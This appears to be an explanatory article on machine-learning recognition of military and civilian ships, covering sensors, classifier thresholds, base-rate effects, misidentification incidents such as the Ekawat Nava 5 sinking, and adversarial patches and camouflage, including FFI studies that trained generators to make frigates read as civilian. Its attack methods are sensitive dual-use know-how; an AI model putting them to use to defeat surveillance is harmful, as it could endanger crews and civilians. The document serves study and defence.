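# Adversarial attacks on the recognition of military and civilian vessels

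## How automated surveillance decides whether a ship is military

Vessel recognition means finding a ship in sensor data and assigning it a type, such as frigate, tanker or fishing boat. Navies, coast guards and satellite analysts increasingly leave the first pass to machine-learning models, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort images. Naval operations require an early judgement of the risk each vessel poses, and *Vessel classification for naval operations* (den Hollander, van Rooij and colleagues, 2021) treats the vessel's type as the basis of that judgement.

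A model typically assigns a ship a type, and people decide in advance which types count as military. A ship's type does not always show whether it is a threat. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026), a study of port defence, describes how Houthi forces in Yemen have used fishing boats to attack merchant ships in the Red Sea. A model that correctly labels such a boat "fishing" still misses the threat.

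### What each sensor reveals

Suppose a grey ship 120 metres long is heading for a port. A satellite may record it first, while it is still far beyond the horizon. Optical satellites take photographs in daylight and clear weather, and a sharp photograph shows the layout of the deck. Synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) forms images from radar echoes, so it works at night and through cloud, but its images are harder to interpret because they have a single channel, and therefore no colour, and many are coarse. *A Survey on SAR ship classification using Deep Learning* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2025) puts the resolution of Sentinel-1, a European group of radar satellites, at about 20 metres. At that resolution the ship would span about six pixels. An analyst could locate it and estimate its length, but could not make out a gun or a mast. Other radar satellites produce finer images. One study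 in the survey used TerraSAR-X images at 3 metres per pixel, in which the same ship would span forty pixels.

Ship detection is usually measured by AP50, an average precision that is higher when a model finds more ships with fewer false alarms. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. *Dark Ship Detection via Optical and SAR Collaboration* (Li, 2025) reports an AP50 of 0.986 on optical images and 0.903 on SAR images. Scores also depend on ship size. The model in *SAR Small Ship Detection Based on Enhanced YOLO Network* (Jia, 2025) scored 91% and 95% on two SAR collections but 77.2% on a collection of small ships. All of these figures measure only how well a model finds ships, and the further step of identifying a ship's type is usually harder.

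As the ship comes closer, coastal radar picks it up. The radar repeatedly measures its range and bearing, and software joins the measurements into a track that shows the ship's speed and course but not its type.

The port may also receive a broadcast from the automatic identification system (AIS), in which a ship reports its own name, type and position. SOLAS, the international convention on safety at sea, requires larger vessels and passenger ships to carry a transponder, but not small craft. AIS is the only one of these channels that states a ship's type explicitly, but Reifschneider notes that crews enter the name and type by hand, that the entries are unreliable in practice, and that some ships falsify them. A missing broadcast doesn't prove bad intent, because many legitimate small boats don't transmit.

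Analysts can compare AIS broadcasts with satellite images to look for ships that are not transmitting. Li's method matched 96.03% of ships in optical images and 74.24% of ships in SAR images to an AIS report. Some of the unmatched ships may have switched off their transponders, and the method may have failed to match others.

Cameras on the shore or on a patrol ship are used last. Electro-optical cameras record visible light, and infrared cameras record heat and so work in the dark. Both show the outline of the hull, superstructure and masts, which distinguishes a frigate from a ferry. Early warnings are the most useful, but a ship that is still far away appears small and blurred. To measure how this affects recognition, den Hollander and colleagues shrank ship photographs from the public MARVEL collection and lowered their contrast. They also tested their models on several weeks of recordings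 from Rotterdam harbour in changing weather.

A human lookout can read the same images but cannot watch all of them continuously. Reifschneider cites a simulated closed-circuit television watch in which two-thirds of the operators missed a conspicuous event within their field of attention, and experienced staff did no better than novices. These limits are a large part of the case for automation. With automation, the label for a silent ship depends largely on its appearance, which its owner can change.

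### From an image to the word "military"

Automated surveillance uses two kinds of model to decide whether a ship is military. A detector draws a box around each ship in an image and labels the ship. A classifier assigns a single label to an image already known to show a ship. Some systems combine the two, using the detector to crop out each ship and the classifier to label it.

To a computer, an image x is a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. A neural network passes this grid through many layers of arithmetic. Early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, later ones to combinations such as a mast above a hull. In training, software adjusts the weights in these layers until the outputs match the labels that people have supplied. The last layer of a typical classifier produces one raw score z for each type, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

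p(type k) = exp(z_k) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all types j)

When a model gives a probability for each type of ship, the probability of "military" is the sum over the military types. In an invented example, the model gives an approaching ship a probability of 0.40 for cargo ship, 0.35 for frigate and 0.25 for corvette, so the probability of "military" is 0.60. The system labels the ship military if the operator has set the threshold at 0.5, but not if it is set at 0.7. If the software reports only the most likely single type, the screen shows "cargo ship", even though the model rates the ship as more likely military than not. All three labels come from the same model and the same image. Whoever configures the system chooses among them, and that choice ought to depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would cause.

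A detector also drops any box whose confidence falls below a set threshold, so the operator gets no report of a ship at all.

The formula makes the probabilities add up to one, so a classifier that is shown a ship type missing from its list still spreads all of its confidence over the types it has. This makes the choice of classes important. Den Hollander and colleagues describe a trade-off between making the classes relevant to risk and making each one broad enough to supply plenty of training images. They compared several groupings of the MARVEL classes on both counts.

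*Deep Learning-Based Maritime Vessel Classification for Target Recognition* (Kaplan and Saray, 2026) describes models built for a military purpose that classify ships into eight military types, from fast-attack craft to aircraft carriers, and five civilian ones. Kaplan works in the research department of the Turkish Coast Guard Command. The paper reports precision and recall for each type. For frigates, precision is the share of ships labelled "frigate" that are frigates, and recall is the share of frigates that the model labels correctly. The model that worked on unprocessed photographs had 95.24% precision and 93.63% recall for frigates, and about 92% on both measures for cargo ships.

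The paper's text gives this model an average accuracy of 99.44%, but its table of results gives 90.95%, so the headline figure deserves caution. Scores by ship type also don't settle how well the model separates warships from merchant ships. The paper reports that frigates and destroyers are easy to confuse, and mistaking one for the other lowers the scores even though both are military.

### Where the training images come from

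Kaplan and Saray gathered 29,337 ship photographs from public websites and used 20,600 of them for training. Expert annotators drew boxes around the ships and assigned their types. Existing models sped up part of the labelling, and people checked the results. Photographers like warships, so public websites are an easy source of pictures of them. But the test images came from the same collection, so the scores measure performance on web photographs and may not hold for distant ships in haze.

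SAR images need another method, because hardly anyone can identify a ship from six pixels. Researchers match each radar detection to an AIS broadcast from the same place and time, cut out the ship and copy its type from the broadcast. Any errors in the AIS data carry over to the labels. Awais and colleagues call the matching inherently unreliable, since some ships do not transmit and others send noisy or inconsistent messages. A warship that does not transmit gets no label from this procedure, so it cannot be used as a training example. Cargo ships, by contrast, are plentiful, and models learn to recognize them best. Several of the studies in the survey sort ships only into merchant and working types such as cargo, tanker and tug, so their high scores are weak evidence that a model can recognize frigates.

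Images of hostile craft are even scarcer. For his shore-camera detector, Reifschneider merged four public image collections with one he assembled himself, giving 25,262 images with 71,501 labelled vessels. Only 300 of those vessels, about 0.4%, were uncrewed surface vessels (USVs), which people or software steer from a distance.

Governments can pay for better data. Defense Daily reports a $708.3 million contract, called SEQUOIA, for labelling imagery used by the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Defense Department and the intelligence community, though it covers far more than ships. The US Navy has also collected images from its own decks. Applied Intuition, a California company, built the Navy's Data Edge Collection Kit (DECK), which records data from a ship's sensors and prepares it for model training. In DefenseScoop (2026), a company representative compares the kit to the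 continuous data gathering behind driverless cars.

A model trained only once loses accuracy as weather, sea state and cameras change. The US software company Striveworks (2026) says it retrained models within hours during a Navy demonstration and moved them between vessels and sensors, but it published no accuracy figures with that claim.

### Systems in use or on order in late 2026

On 22 October 2026 Applied Intuition announced a production contract to install its Intelligent Perception System on five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers of the US Navy. According to Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026), the system uses shipboard cameras and infrared sensors to detect, track and classify vessels in real time. It marks them on a display for the bridge crew and raises an alert when one is on a potentially dangerous course. It also sends the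 classifications and predicted movements to the combat information center, the room from which the crew directs combat.

The Vanguard USA's *Navy fields Applied Intuition AI on 5 Burke destroyers* reports that the Navy has not named the ships in the order, and that the $25 million price comes from the trade outlet Breaking Defense, not the company's release. Accounts of the earlier DECK prototype differ. Applied Intuition's release on DECK credits it with real-time detection and classification, while The Vanguard USA relays a company statement that it ran no production AI aboard. These accounts could both be true if the kit ran only trial models. The order marks a step from collecting data to relying on the system's output, but the description of that output comes from the seller.

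Satellite recognition is further along, if its vendors are right. In a paid article in Rzeczpospolita, *Tysiące zdjęć, bardzo krótki czas na decyzję*, the Polish company SATIM says that the German and Emirati armed forces, Japan's defence ministry and the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already use its software to detect and classify ships in SAR images. SATIM says manual analysis of one scene takes several hours, or even days in complex cases, while its software takes seconds or minutes. Hanwha Systems of South Korea makes a similar claim about speed for a product it showed in Poland in September, according to The Korea Times' *Hanwha Systems unveils real-time space AI tech at Polish defense expo* (2026).

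Other products aim to follow a particular ship. In September, the American company Vantor won a US Navy contract to supply vessel "fingerprinting" to the Indian Navy and regional partners. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Vantor Books NIWC Pacific Maritime Domain Awareness Contract*, the software finds the same ship in later radar and optical images, even if the ship has turned off or manipulated its AIS.

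Automated recognition is now also used on uncrewed boats, where there may be nobody watching the video. MarineLink's *MARTAC Integrates SEA.AI Maritime Machine Vision on USVs* relays a vendor's description of a camera and thermal system for patrol boats that classifies contacts without human review of the images. Civilian organizations use related methods. Global Fishing Watch, which tracks fishing activity, has published an explainer on how AI detects small fishing vessels in satellite images (Vargas Poulsen, 2026, in *Ask Global Fishing Watch*).

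None of the vendors' announcements includes an error rate, let alone one for telling warships from civilian ships. They are therefore poor evidence of how well the systems work, though they are decent evidence of what navies are buying.

### Adversarial examples and patches

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Write f(x) for the label that a model assigns to the image x, and d for the change. The altered image x + d is an adversarial example when

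f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖d‖ is the size of the change, for instance the largest change to any single pixel, and ε is the limit on it. Without a limit, an attacker could turn a picture of a frigate into a picture of a ferry by replacing every pixel, and a model that answered "ferry" would be correct. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, notes that a change too small for a person to notice can make a model switch to a label the attacker chose.

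An attacker at sea cannot edit the pixels inside a navy's camera, but can alter part of the ship. An adversarial patch is a computed pattern confined to one part of an object and meant to mislead a model. Its effect on the image is

x' = (1 − m)x + mp

where p is the pattern and m is a mask, equal to 1 at each pixel inside the altered area and 0 everywhere else. Outside the mask the formula leaves the original image, and inside it puts the pattern. *Jujutsu* (2021), a paper on defending against patches, describes them with the same kind of mask but writes δ for the pattern. The limits work differently in the two attacks. The change d may touch every pixel but has to stay faint, while p may be as garish as the attacker likes but has to stay inside m. Adversarial camouflage is the name for such patterns when an attacker means to paint or display them on a ship. The formula describes pasting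 a pattern into a picture with software. A painted hull adds distance, viewing angle, light and the limits of the camera.

*Adversarial Patch* (2017) showed that a small printed pattern in a scene could make a classifier report a class chosen by the attacker, regardless of what else was in the scene. *DPatch* (2018) extended patch attacks to detectors. NIST considers detectors harder to attack because the attacker has to change the labels of many overlapping bounding boxes of different sizes.

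Such changes can fool a model that recognises thousands of ships correctly, partly because their effects add up. A picture of 600 by 400 pixels has 240,000 pixels, and each one contributes a little to the raw scores. If a tiny change to each pixel raises the "cargo ship" score by 0.00001, the changes together raise it by 2.4. For the invented ship above, that is enough to cut the probability of "military" from 0.60 to 0.12. Real networks are more complicated than a sum, but they often behave much like one when the changes are small. A patch concentrates the effect in a small area, which produces such strong evidence for one answer that it outweighs the rest of the ship.

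The other part concerns what models learn. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that training data contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but break under slight changes and mean nothing to people. Models learn these patterns because training rewards anything that helps predict the label. To test this, the researchers altered images slightly until a model assigned them a wrong class, then trained a new model on those images with the wrong labels attached. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new model did well on ordinary, correctly labelled images, so the slight alterations must have carried real information about the classes.

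This explanation is probably incomplete. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points to adversarial examples that do not rely on such features and calls them "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one set of trained weights. Features in the data should affect any model trained on similar data, but a blind spot in one model may be absent from another.

### What the attacker wants and knows

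An attack on a detector can either suppress a ship or relabel it. Suppression lowers the detector's confidence below the minimum, so it no longer reports the ship. Relabelling makes the detector report the ship with a false type. In the example above, the attacker only has to push the probability of "military" from 0.60 to just under the operator's threshold, so the false type does not need a high probability. The distinction matters to the defender because a suppressed ship still leaves a radar track with no matching camera report.

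How hard it is to achieve either result depends on what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its structure and trained weights. NIST calls this a very strong assumption but justifies studying it as a worst-case test. A grey-box attacker knows part of the system, perhaps the structure without the weights. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to submit images and see its outputs. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. That figure is more relevant to an online service than to a camera on a naval mast, because outsiders cannot see the results from the camera.

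Without queries, a black-box attacker has to build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works against the target. It often does, because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes and so share weaknesses. Definitions of "grey-box" and "black-box" vary between papers, so their results need to be compared with care. Reifschneider calls an attack grey-box when the attacker's model belongs to the same family as the target but differs in size, and black-box when the target has a different architecture. His black-box attacker makes no queries, so his definition is narrower than NIST's.

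Keeping a model secret protects it less when developers all use similar architectures and training data. Jia, Li, Kaplan and Saray, and Reifschneider all used versions of YOLO, a popular family of detectors, and much of the training data in this field is public. The vendors of the military systems do not name an architecture in their announcements, so outsiders cannot tell how far this applies to those systems.

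Attackers may not need computation to fool a recognition system. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the pictures without computing anything. The equivalent at sea is physical disguise, which means changing a ship's real appearance to look like another type, without reference to any model.

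## What each kind of recognition error costs, and whom it helps

A computed pattern and a coat of paint can cause the same recognition error. The system may classify a warship as civilian, classify a civilian ship as military, fail to report a ship at all, or return a label too uncertain to act on. Haze, distance and limited training data cause all four errors even without an attack. An attacker makes one of them more likely, depending on their goal.

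A recognition error doesn't always harm the side that makes it. If a navy overlooks a warship, it mainly endangers its own people, but if it mistakes a trawler for a threat, it endangers the trawler's crew.

### A warship read as civilian

The navy that owns the warship has the most obvious reason to want this error. A frigate that appears on the other side's display as a cargo ship can come closer or stay longer before anyone sends an aircraft to look. The operator of an explosive boat benefits from the same error but needs it to last only minutes. Reifschneider notes that a boat at 40 knots covers five nautical miles in under eight minutes. A defender who mistakes it for a fishing boat for five of those minutes has less than three left to respond.

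In intelligence work, the damage is slower. An analyst who counts warships in satellite images to track a fleet gets too low a number if some are labelled "cargo ship", and such an ordinary label gives no reason to look again. A presence check, which raises an alarm when radar tracks a contact that the camera does not detect, also misses the error because the camera has detected the ship and only the label is wrong. For this reason, Reifschneider treats a false civilian label as a more severe threat than a missing label.

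Disguising a hostile vessel as a fishing boat may later endanger civilian crews nearby. Once a navy learns that a vessel recognised as a fishing boat can be hostile, it has grounds to suspect the next one. The Diplomat's *China's Maritime Militia Upends Rules on Naval Warfare* (2015) warned of this danger from China's maritime militia, fishing vessels whose crews the state trains and supports to operate in disputed waters. By supporting the fleet, these boats may turn fishing vessels into lawful targets in a war, and genuine fishermen from China and neighbouring countries could die as a result. This is a prediction about a war that has not happened, but the mechanism is plausible.

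### A civilian ship read as military

Few civilian crews would want their vessel mistaken for a warship, but someone else might. False warships can draw patrols to the wrong place or make a small fleet look larger. A strike on a fishing boat also discredits whoever ordered it, which could help an opponent. These motives are inferences. In the best-documented case with deaths, nobody was trying to fool a recognition system, and the accounts describe sailors judging by eye and by radio.

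On 18 November 2008 the Indian frigate INS Tabar, on patrol against pirates in the Gulf of Aden, sank what the Indian navy called a pirate "mother ship", a vessel from which pirates launch smaller boats. It was the Ekawat Nava 5, a Thai-owned trawler that pirates had seized hours earlier as it carried fishing equipment from Oman to Yemen. In CBS News' *Official*, the head of the International Maritime Bureau's piracy reporting centre said one crew member had died and 14 were missing. Fishermen rescued the only known survivor, a Cambodian sailor, several days later.

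The navy defended its decision, saying that the Tabar had asked the vessel to stop for a search, that those aboard had threatened to blow up the frigate, and that the Tabar fired only after coming under fire (Buncombe, 2008, *Pirate 'mother ship' sunk by India was Thai trawler*). A spokesman said that "both its description and its intent were that of a pirate ship". Another officer told the broadcaster VOA that the frigate's crew saw no markings suggesting that it was a seized fishing boat (Herman, *Indian Navy Insists Destroyed Ship in Gulf of Aden Was Controlled by*). The fight ended after nightfall, but CBS News could not establish whether darkness played a part.

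Coalition forces in the area had better information, because the maritime bureau had sent them photographs of the trawler. The bureau had no direct link to the Indian navy, and it is unclear whether the photographs ever reached India. The British navy had told the owner to wait, because an attack on the pirates could harm the crew. The owner, writing as an interested party in *Indian warship sinks fishing vessel Ekawatnava 5* (Sirichai-Ekawat), adds that India had said the "mother ship" routinely hijacked other vessels. That is very unlikely to be true of the trawler, which pirates had held for only a few hours.

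The navy's label was partly right, since armed pirates did control the boat, but it left out the hostages. The photographs and a phone call might have saved them. A good recognition model probably would not have, because even if it had correctly identified the boat as a trawler, the gunmen would still have been on deck.

The case also shows how many people one label can affect at sea. A commander on land must judge whether a particular person is a fighter or a civilian. In naval warfare the target is the vessel, as *Some current and enduring challenges in the application and interpretation* explains, so a single judgement covers everyone aboard. Zeith (2026), in *Waging warfare at sea*, an article for the International Committee of the Red Cross, adds that commanders often have to decide on incomplete information because of distance. Zeith rates the risk of mistaking civilians for military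 targets as high where commercial, fishing and military vessels share crowded waters.

More recent incidents are harder to judge. The US military confirmed strikes on 13 February 2026 in or near the waters of St Vincent and the Grenadines, against vessels it had identified as threats. A local fishermen's organisation says that three fishermen from St Lucia were aboard one of them and calls this a failure of identification, according to St Vincent Times' *NFO issues urgent alert after US military boat strike in SVG waters*. Their presence does not establish what the boat was doing. In another case, even the attacker's identity is disputed. The crews of two Ecuadorean fishing boats say that drones attacked them in March and that they were then held prisoner aboard US military vessels, but the Pentagon denies any involvement, according to Los Angeles Times' *The mystery of the sunken Ecuadorean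 fishing boats* (2026).

Neither incident is a documented misidentification, but the fear of one already affects people's work. The organisation in St Vincent told its members to make their boats clearly identifiable and warned that leaving port at one in the morning, as tuna fishermen do, raises the risk that a military crew will mistake them for someone else.

### A ship that nobody reports

Smugglers, illegal fishers and warships all gain if a detector overlooks them. A port with radar still has a track to investigate, but an analyst who relies on a single satellite image of waters far offshore may have no other evidence of the ship, in which case it goes unrecorded.

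Ordinary misses make those caused by an attack harder to spot. Reifschneider's detectors missed between 4% and 9% of undisguised uncrewed boats in shore images, and missed more in severe simulated viewing conditions. A defender who sees a radar track with no camera report therefore can't tell at first whether the cause is an attack, bad weather or an ordinary failure, and has to send someone to look or at least turn another camera on the spot.

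Most honest crews would rather be detected, because a pattern that hid their boat from patrols could also hide it from ships that would otherwise steer around it. Systems like the one on order for the US Navy's destroyers also warn the bridge about vessels on a dangerous course, but they cannot warn it about a fishing boat they have failed to detect.

Ships also go unreported when nobody is looking. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI), a research project that tracks activity in the South China Sea, counts Chinese militia vessels in satellite images because most of them do not show up reliably on AIS. AMTI's 2025 count, *All Together Now*, checked each reef about four times a month and estimated the numbers for the days between by linear interpolation. It therefore missed any boat that came and went between two images. The method is sensible for estimating the size of a fleet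 over a year, but poor for detecting a single vessel on a particular day.

### A label too uncertain to act on

Some governments want a rival to be unsure whether a boat is fishing or on duty, because that doubt helps them press a territorial claim without starting a war. The rival can either treat the boat as a fishing boat and let it stay, or treat it as a naval vessel and look like the aggressor.

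In August 2026, a reconnaissance aircraft of Apex Aviation, a private Taiwanese company, found the Chinese fishing boat Minfudingyu 07902 more than 30 nautical miles off Taiwan's east coast, along with a coast guard cutter and a research ship. The company documented the group with radar, infrared images and AIS, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China militia boat spotted for first time off Taiwan's east coast*. Identifying the fishing boat did not establish why it was there.

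Apex described the boat as one that doubles as a militia vessel, and an anonymous senior Taiwanese official said the authorities had identified it as part of the militia. The coast guard publicly said only that the boat showed the "characteristics" of militia activity, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says China using militia boats to expand 'battlefield preparation'*. Apex's own defence director said a single sighting could not establish the vessels' missions or prove that they were coordinating, according to UA.News' *Chinese maritime militia vessel spotted off eastern Taiwan*. China has repeatedly called its operations off Taiwan's east coast lawful.

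The coast guard still had to respond. It sent a patrol boat to drive the fishing boat away, put the fishing boat on a priority watchlist and said it would keep tracking it. It also complained that such operations add to the surveillance burden on Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines. That burden can grow quickly. According to Shephard's *Chinese maritime militia puts naval surveillance to the test*, a militia vessel launched 22 small boats near a Philippine-held position on 9 October, which increased the number of contacts from one to 23.

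Software can create the same kind of doubt. Reifschneider's class-motion check tests whether a ship moves as ships of its assigned type normally do. It returns no result when the radar track is too short or when it has no record of normal motion for the type, as with "military" and "unknown". Returning no result is better than guessing, but a person must then judge the contact. An attacker who cannot obtain a false label may settle for the delay this causes, because a boat eight minutes away needs only a short one. If the contact is an innocent fishing boat, a patrol boat may come alongside and the crew may lose a day's work.

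### How a good overall score can hide an attack

The four errors do not show up equally in the figures that developers publish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surveillance system handles 1,000 contacts in a week and that 10 of them are warships. The system labels 95% of warships and 98% of civilian ships correctly. On average it flags 9.5 of the warships as military, along with 2% of the 990 civilian ships, or 19.8. The operator sees about 29 flags, and only a third of them are warships:

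share of flags that are warships = (10 × 0.95) / (10 × 0.95 + 990 × 0.02) = 9.5 / 29.3 ≈ 0.32

Warships are so rare (a low base rate) that the system flags more civilian ships than warships, even though it mislabels only a small percentage of civilian ships and catches nearly all the warships. For even half the flags to be warships, the system would have to label about 99% of civilian ships correctly.

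Suppose an attack cuts the share of warships labeled correctly from 95% to 50%. The last column of the table is for a useless program that labels every vessel "civilian".

| Invented week of 1,000 contacts | No attack | Attack on warship labels | Always "civilian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warships flagged, of 10 | 9.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Civilian ships flagged, of 990 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 0 |
| Share of flags that are warships | 32% | 20% | no flags |
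| Overall accuracy | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.0% |

The system used to miss one warship every two weeks and now misses five a week. Its overall accuracy, the share of all contacts labelled correctly, has dropped by less than half a percentage point, and the useless program is more accurate both before and after the attack. The operator may not notice the attack, because a drop from 29 flags to 25 looks like a quiet week. Someone could detect it at once by continuously measuring the share of warships labelled correctly, using ships whose identity is known from another source.

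Suppose an attacker who wants false alarms reduces the share of civilian ships the system labels correctly to 95%. False flags then rise from about 20 to about 50, and overall accuracy falls to 95.0%. That drop is more than six times as large as the first one, although the system still finds as many warships as before. At ten minutes a flag, staff spend about ten hours a week checking flags instead of about five.

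Real false-alarm rates can be higher than the invented 2%. Reifschneider combined two motion checks, which flagged 4.9% of harmless approaches overall and 12.3% of those by recreational craft. These rates are not directly comparable with the 2%, because a motion check measures something different from a camera label, but a 4.9% rate would produce about 49 false alarms in the invented week.

Precision also depends on the mix of ships in the test. With the same error rates but 500 warships and 500 civilian ships, the invented system would raise 485 flags, and 475 of them, or 98%, would be for warships. Kaplan and Saray measured their precision for frigates on web photographs, where warships are probably far more common than in a busy shipping lane. A navy that used their model at sea should expect lower precision.

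### Ships that fit neither class

All this arithmetic assumes that every ship has one correct label, military or civilian. Many ships don't.

A ship's legal status as a warship depends largely on its command and paperwork. The 1907 Hague Convention on converting merchant ships into warships requires a commissioned officer in command, a crew under military discipline and external marks, but no guns or minimum size. A camera may be able to read the marks, but it can't show whether the captain holds a commission.

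Naval auxiliaries are even harder to classify. Armed forces own or control these ships and use them for non-commercial work, such as carrying fuel and stores, but don't commission them as warships. No treaty gives a general definition of them, and states need not mark or announce them. In early 2024, two American minehunters, both warships, practised clearing mines with RFA Cardigan Bay, a British auxiliary. A system with two classes has to put Cardigan Bay in one of them, and the choice depends on what the user wants to know.

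Merchant ships can also carry weapons or troops, and a ferry with soldiers below deck looks like any other ferry. On Christmas Day 2025, photographs appeared online of a Chinese container ship with missile launchers, radars and a close-in defensive gun on deck. Naval News' *Container Ship Turned Missile Battery Spotted in China* confirmed from satellite images that the ship was in Shanghai. TWZ's *Chinese Cargo Ship Packed Full Of Modular Missile Launchers Emerges* counted 60 launch cells, two-thirds as many as on an early Arleigh Burke-class destroyer. The pictures do not prove that the weapons work. Within weeks the ship, Zhong Da 79, had swapped most of its launchers for a truck-mounted drone catapult, according to The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Container Ship Gets Mobile Launch Track for Drone Fighters* (2026). A label that an analyst assigned in November could have been wrong by Christmas,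 even though the hull had not changed.

Some military work may not be visible in photographs. *Chinese Cargo Ships Clandestinely Gather Signals Intelligence* (Trevithick, 2026) relays a report that Chinese cargo ships collect electronic signals while trading. If the report is right, the label "cargo ship" is accurate for these vessels but omits their intelligence work.

China's maritime militia poses the problem on the largest scale. AMTI counted a daily average of 241 militia vessels at 12 reefs in 2025, up from 232 the year before and the highest in any year it has measured. Some belong to a professional force, but most belong to a subsidised fishing fleet. The U.S. Naval Institute's *One Nation's Fishing Fleet, Another Nation's Pirates* cites estimates of up to 200,000 vessels for the militia as a whole. AMTI counts only boats present at certain reefs, but the gap still suggests how much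 depends on who counts as a member. The Diplomat (2020) points out that many of the fishing cooperatives in the militia are ordinary fishing organisations.

Legal writers do not give one answer either. The U.S. Naval Institute article holds that militia fishing vessels cannot count as warships. *The Law of Naval Warfare and China's Maritime Militia* argues that warships may engage fishing vessels that assist enemy forces, and that distinguishing those vessels from legitimate ones may be virtually impossible. The two positions are compatible, because a ship can be a lawful target without being a warship. "Military" might mean that a ship was built for war, that armed forces control it, that an enemy may lawfully attack it, or that it is dangerous right now. The Ekawat Nava 5 was dangerous when the Tabar met it, but it had not been built for war and no armed force controlled it.

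The definition of "military" can change a score more than an attack does. Suppose that 20 of the 990 civilian ships in the invented week are militia trawlers, and that the system labels nearly all of them civilian. If the evaluator counts militia as civilian, the system finds 95% of military ships. If the evaluator counts them as military, there are 30 military ships and the system finds about 10 of them, so the figure drops to 33% even though nobody has painted a hull or altered an image.

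AMTI counts a vessel as militia if it lies at one of the reefs and measures between 45 and 65 metres, a length common among Chinese militia trawlers and rare among other vessels in the disputed waters. The rule is reasonable for counting a fleet from above, but it could give two identical trawlers different labels if one is at a reef and the other is on a fishing ground. A model that sees only the hull cannot learn to tell them apart. It would do better to report what the image shows, such as "trawler, about 50 metres", and leave people with other evidence to judge whom the trawler works for.

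## Painted patterns that make a frigate read as civilian

Unlike a militia trawler, a frigate is military under almost any definition, so a classifier that calls it civilian is wrong. In three studies in 2019 and 2020, researchers at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) tested whether someone could cause that mistake on purpose. They added computed patterns to photographs of frigates and tested the altered images on classifiers trained to distinguish military from civilian ships. The patterns usually fooled the classifier FFI had designed them for, but mostly failed against others.

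Adversarial camouflage for warships starts with these studies, and they remain the most direct published tests of the military-civilian decision.

### Why a defence institute tried it

Armed forces have traditionally designed camouflage to fool human observers. In *Adversarial camouflage for naval vessels*, Aurdal, Løkken and colleagues (2019) expected navies to face weapons that use artificial intelligence. They asked whether a pattern could confuse such a weapon, and what the pattern would look like. The "attacker" here is therefore the frigate's owner, who wants to protect the ship from the enemy's classifier.

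*Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels* (Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues, 2020) explains why navies' existing ways to avoid recognition may not be enough. A navy can reduce a ship's visible and infrared signature, but not to zero, and decoys and smoke hide a ship only briefly. If an enemy camera is going to record the frigate anyway, the navy can still try to make the image hard for software to interpret. The paper compares this approach to dazzle paint, the wartime patterns that made a ship's speed and heading hard to judge.

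### The classifiers

The September 2020 study used seven classifiers, all residual networks (ResNets), a standard design for image recognition. They had 18, 34, 50 or 101 layers. Using several depths let the researchers check whether a pattern made against one network also worked on another.

FFI trained three of the classifiers, the broad ones, on 93,000 photographs of many kinds of ship, 68,000 civilian and 25,000 military. It trained the other four, the narrow ones, on only 1,800 photographs of frigates and 1,800 of cruise ships. The photographs came from shipspotting.com, where enthusiasts upload pictures with the ship's name and type, and FFI used greyscale versions for all training and testing. Each classifier gave two probabilities, one for "military" and one for "civilian", which added up to 1.

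From the website's military ships, the researchers kept mostly those still in service and removed classes that also occur in civilian shipping. That left battleships, corvettes, cruisers, fast-attack craft, frigates and landing ships. The classifiers' military examples therefore had no category for the auxiliaries that carry a navy's fuel and stores.

Removing the shared classes gave the classifiers an easier problem than a navy faces. It also limits what the results show about other ships. A frigate looks very different from a cruise ship, so changing its label takes a strong pattern. A military supply ship may already look much like a merchant ship and might need a weaker pattern or none at all, but FFI did not test this.

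Before attacking the seven classifiers, the researchers checked that each could label 91 cruise ships and 100 frigates with at most three errors, an accuracy of at least 98.4%. All seven passed. The check included no corvettes, tankers or fishing boats, so it provides little evidence of how well the broad classifiers handled the other ships they were trained on. A high score on such a test also doesn't rule out weakness to an attack, since the same classifiers later failed on patterned frigates.

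### How a generator learns from a frozen classifier

FFI used a second neural network, called a generator, to produce the patterns. The researchers chose 500 photographs of frigates and marked an area on each ship that the pattern could cover. Software then placed the generator's pattern inside that area and blended it in to make it look more like paint.

The classifier estimated the probability that the ship in each altered photograph was military. If that figure was still 97% for the frigate, for example, the training software worked backwards through the classifier to calculate how a small change in each part of the pattern would raise or lower it. The software then adjusted the generator so that its next pattern would lower the figure. Many repetitions of this process gradually made the generator's patterns more effective.

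With p for the pattern and x' for the altered photograph, the generator's task is roughly this:

find the p that makes the average of M(x') over the training photographs as small as possible

Here M(x') is the classifier's probability that the altered ship is military. The average matters because a pattern that works in one photograph may depend on its light and viewing angle. A navy can't repaint its frigate for every camera, so it needs a pattern that works in many pictures.

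FFI calls this arrangement a generative adversarial network, or GAN. In an ordinary GAN, one network learns to make artificial images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones, so each has to improve as the other does. FFI instead froze its classifiers, keeping their weights fixed while the generator learned. A frozen classifier is easier to fool than one that a navy retrains on photographs of the painted frigate.

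Working backwards through the classifier also requires its weights, so every pattern in these studies began as a white-box attack on at least one network, even when the researchers later tested it on others.

### Checking that the pattern itself mattered

The researchers tested whether a pattern might fool a classifier merely by covering the parts of the ship that the classifier relies on, in which case any large sticker would work. They showed the classifiers the original frigates, then the same frigates with pieces of cruise-ship photographs in the marked areas, and then with a checkerboard in those areas. All the classifiers confidently labelled the frigates military each time.

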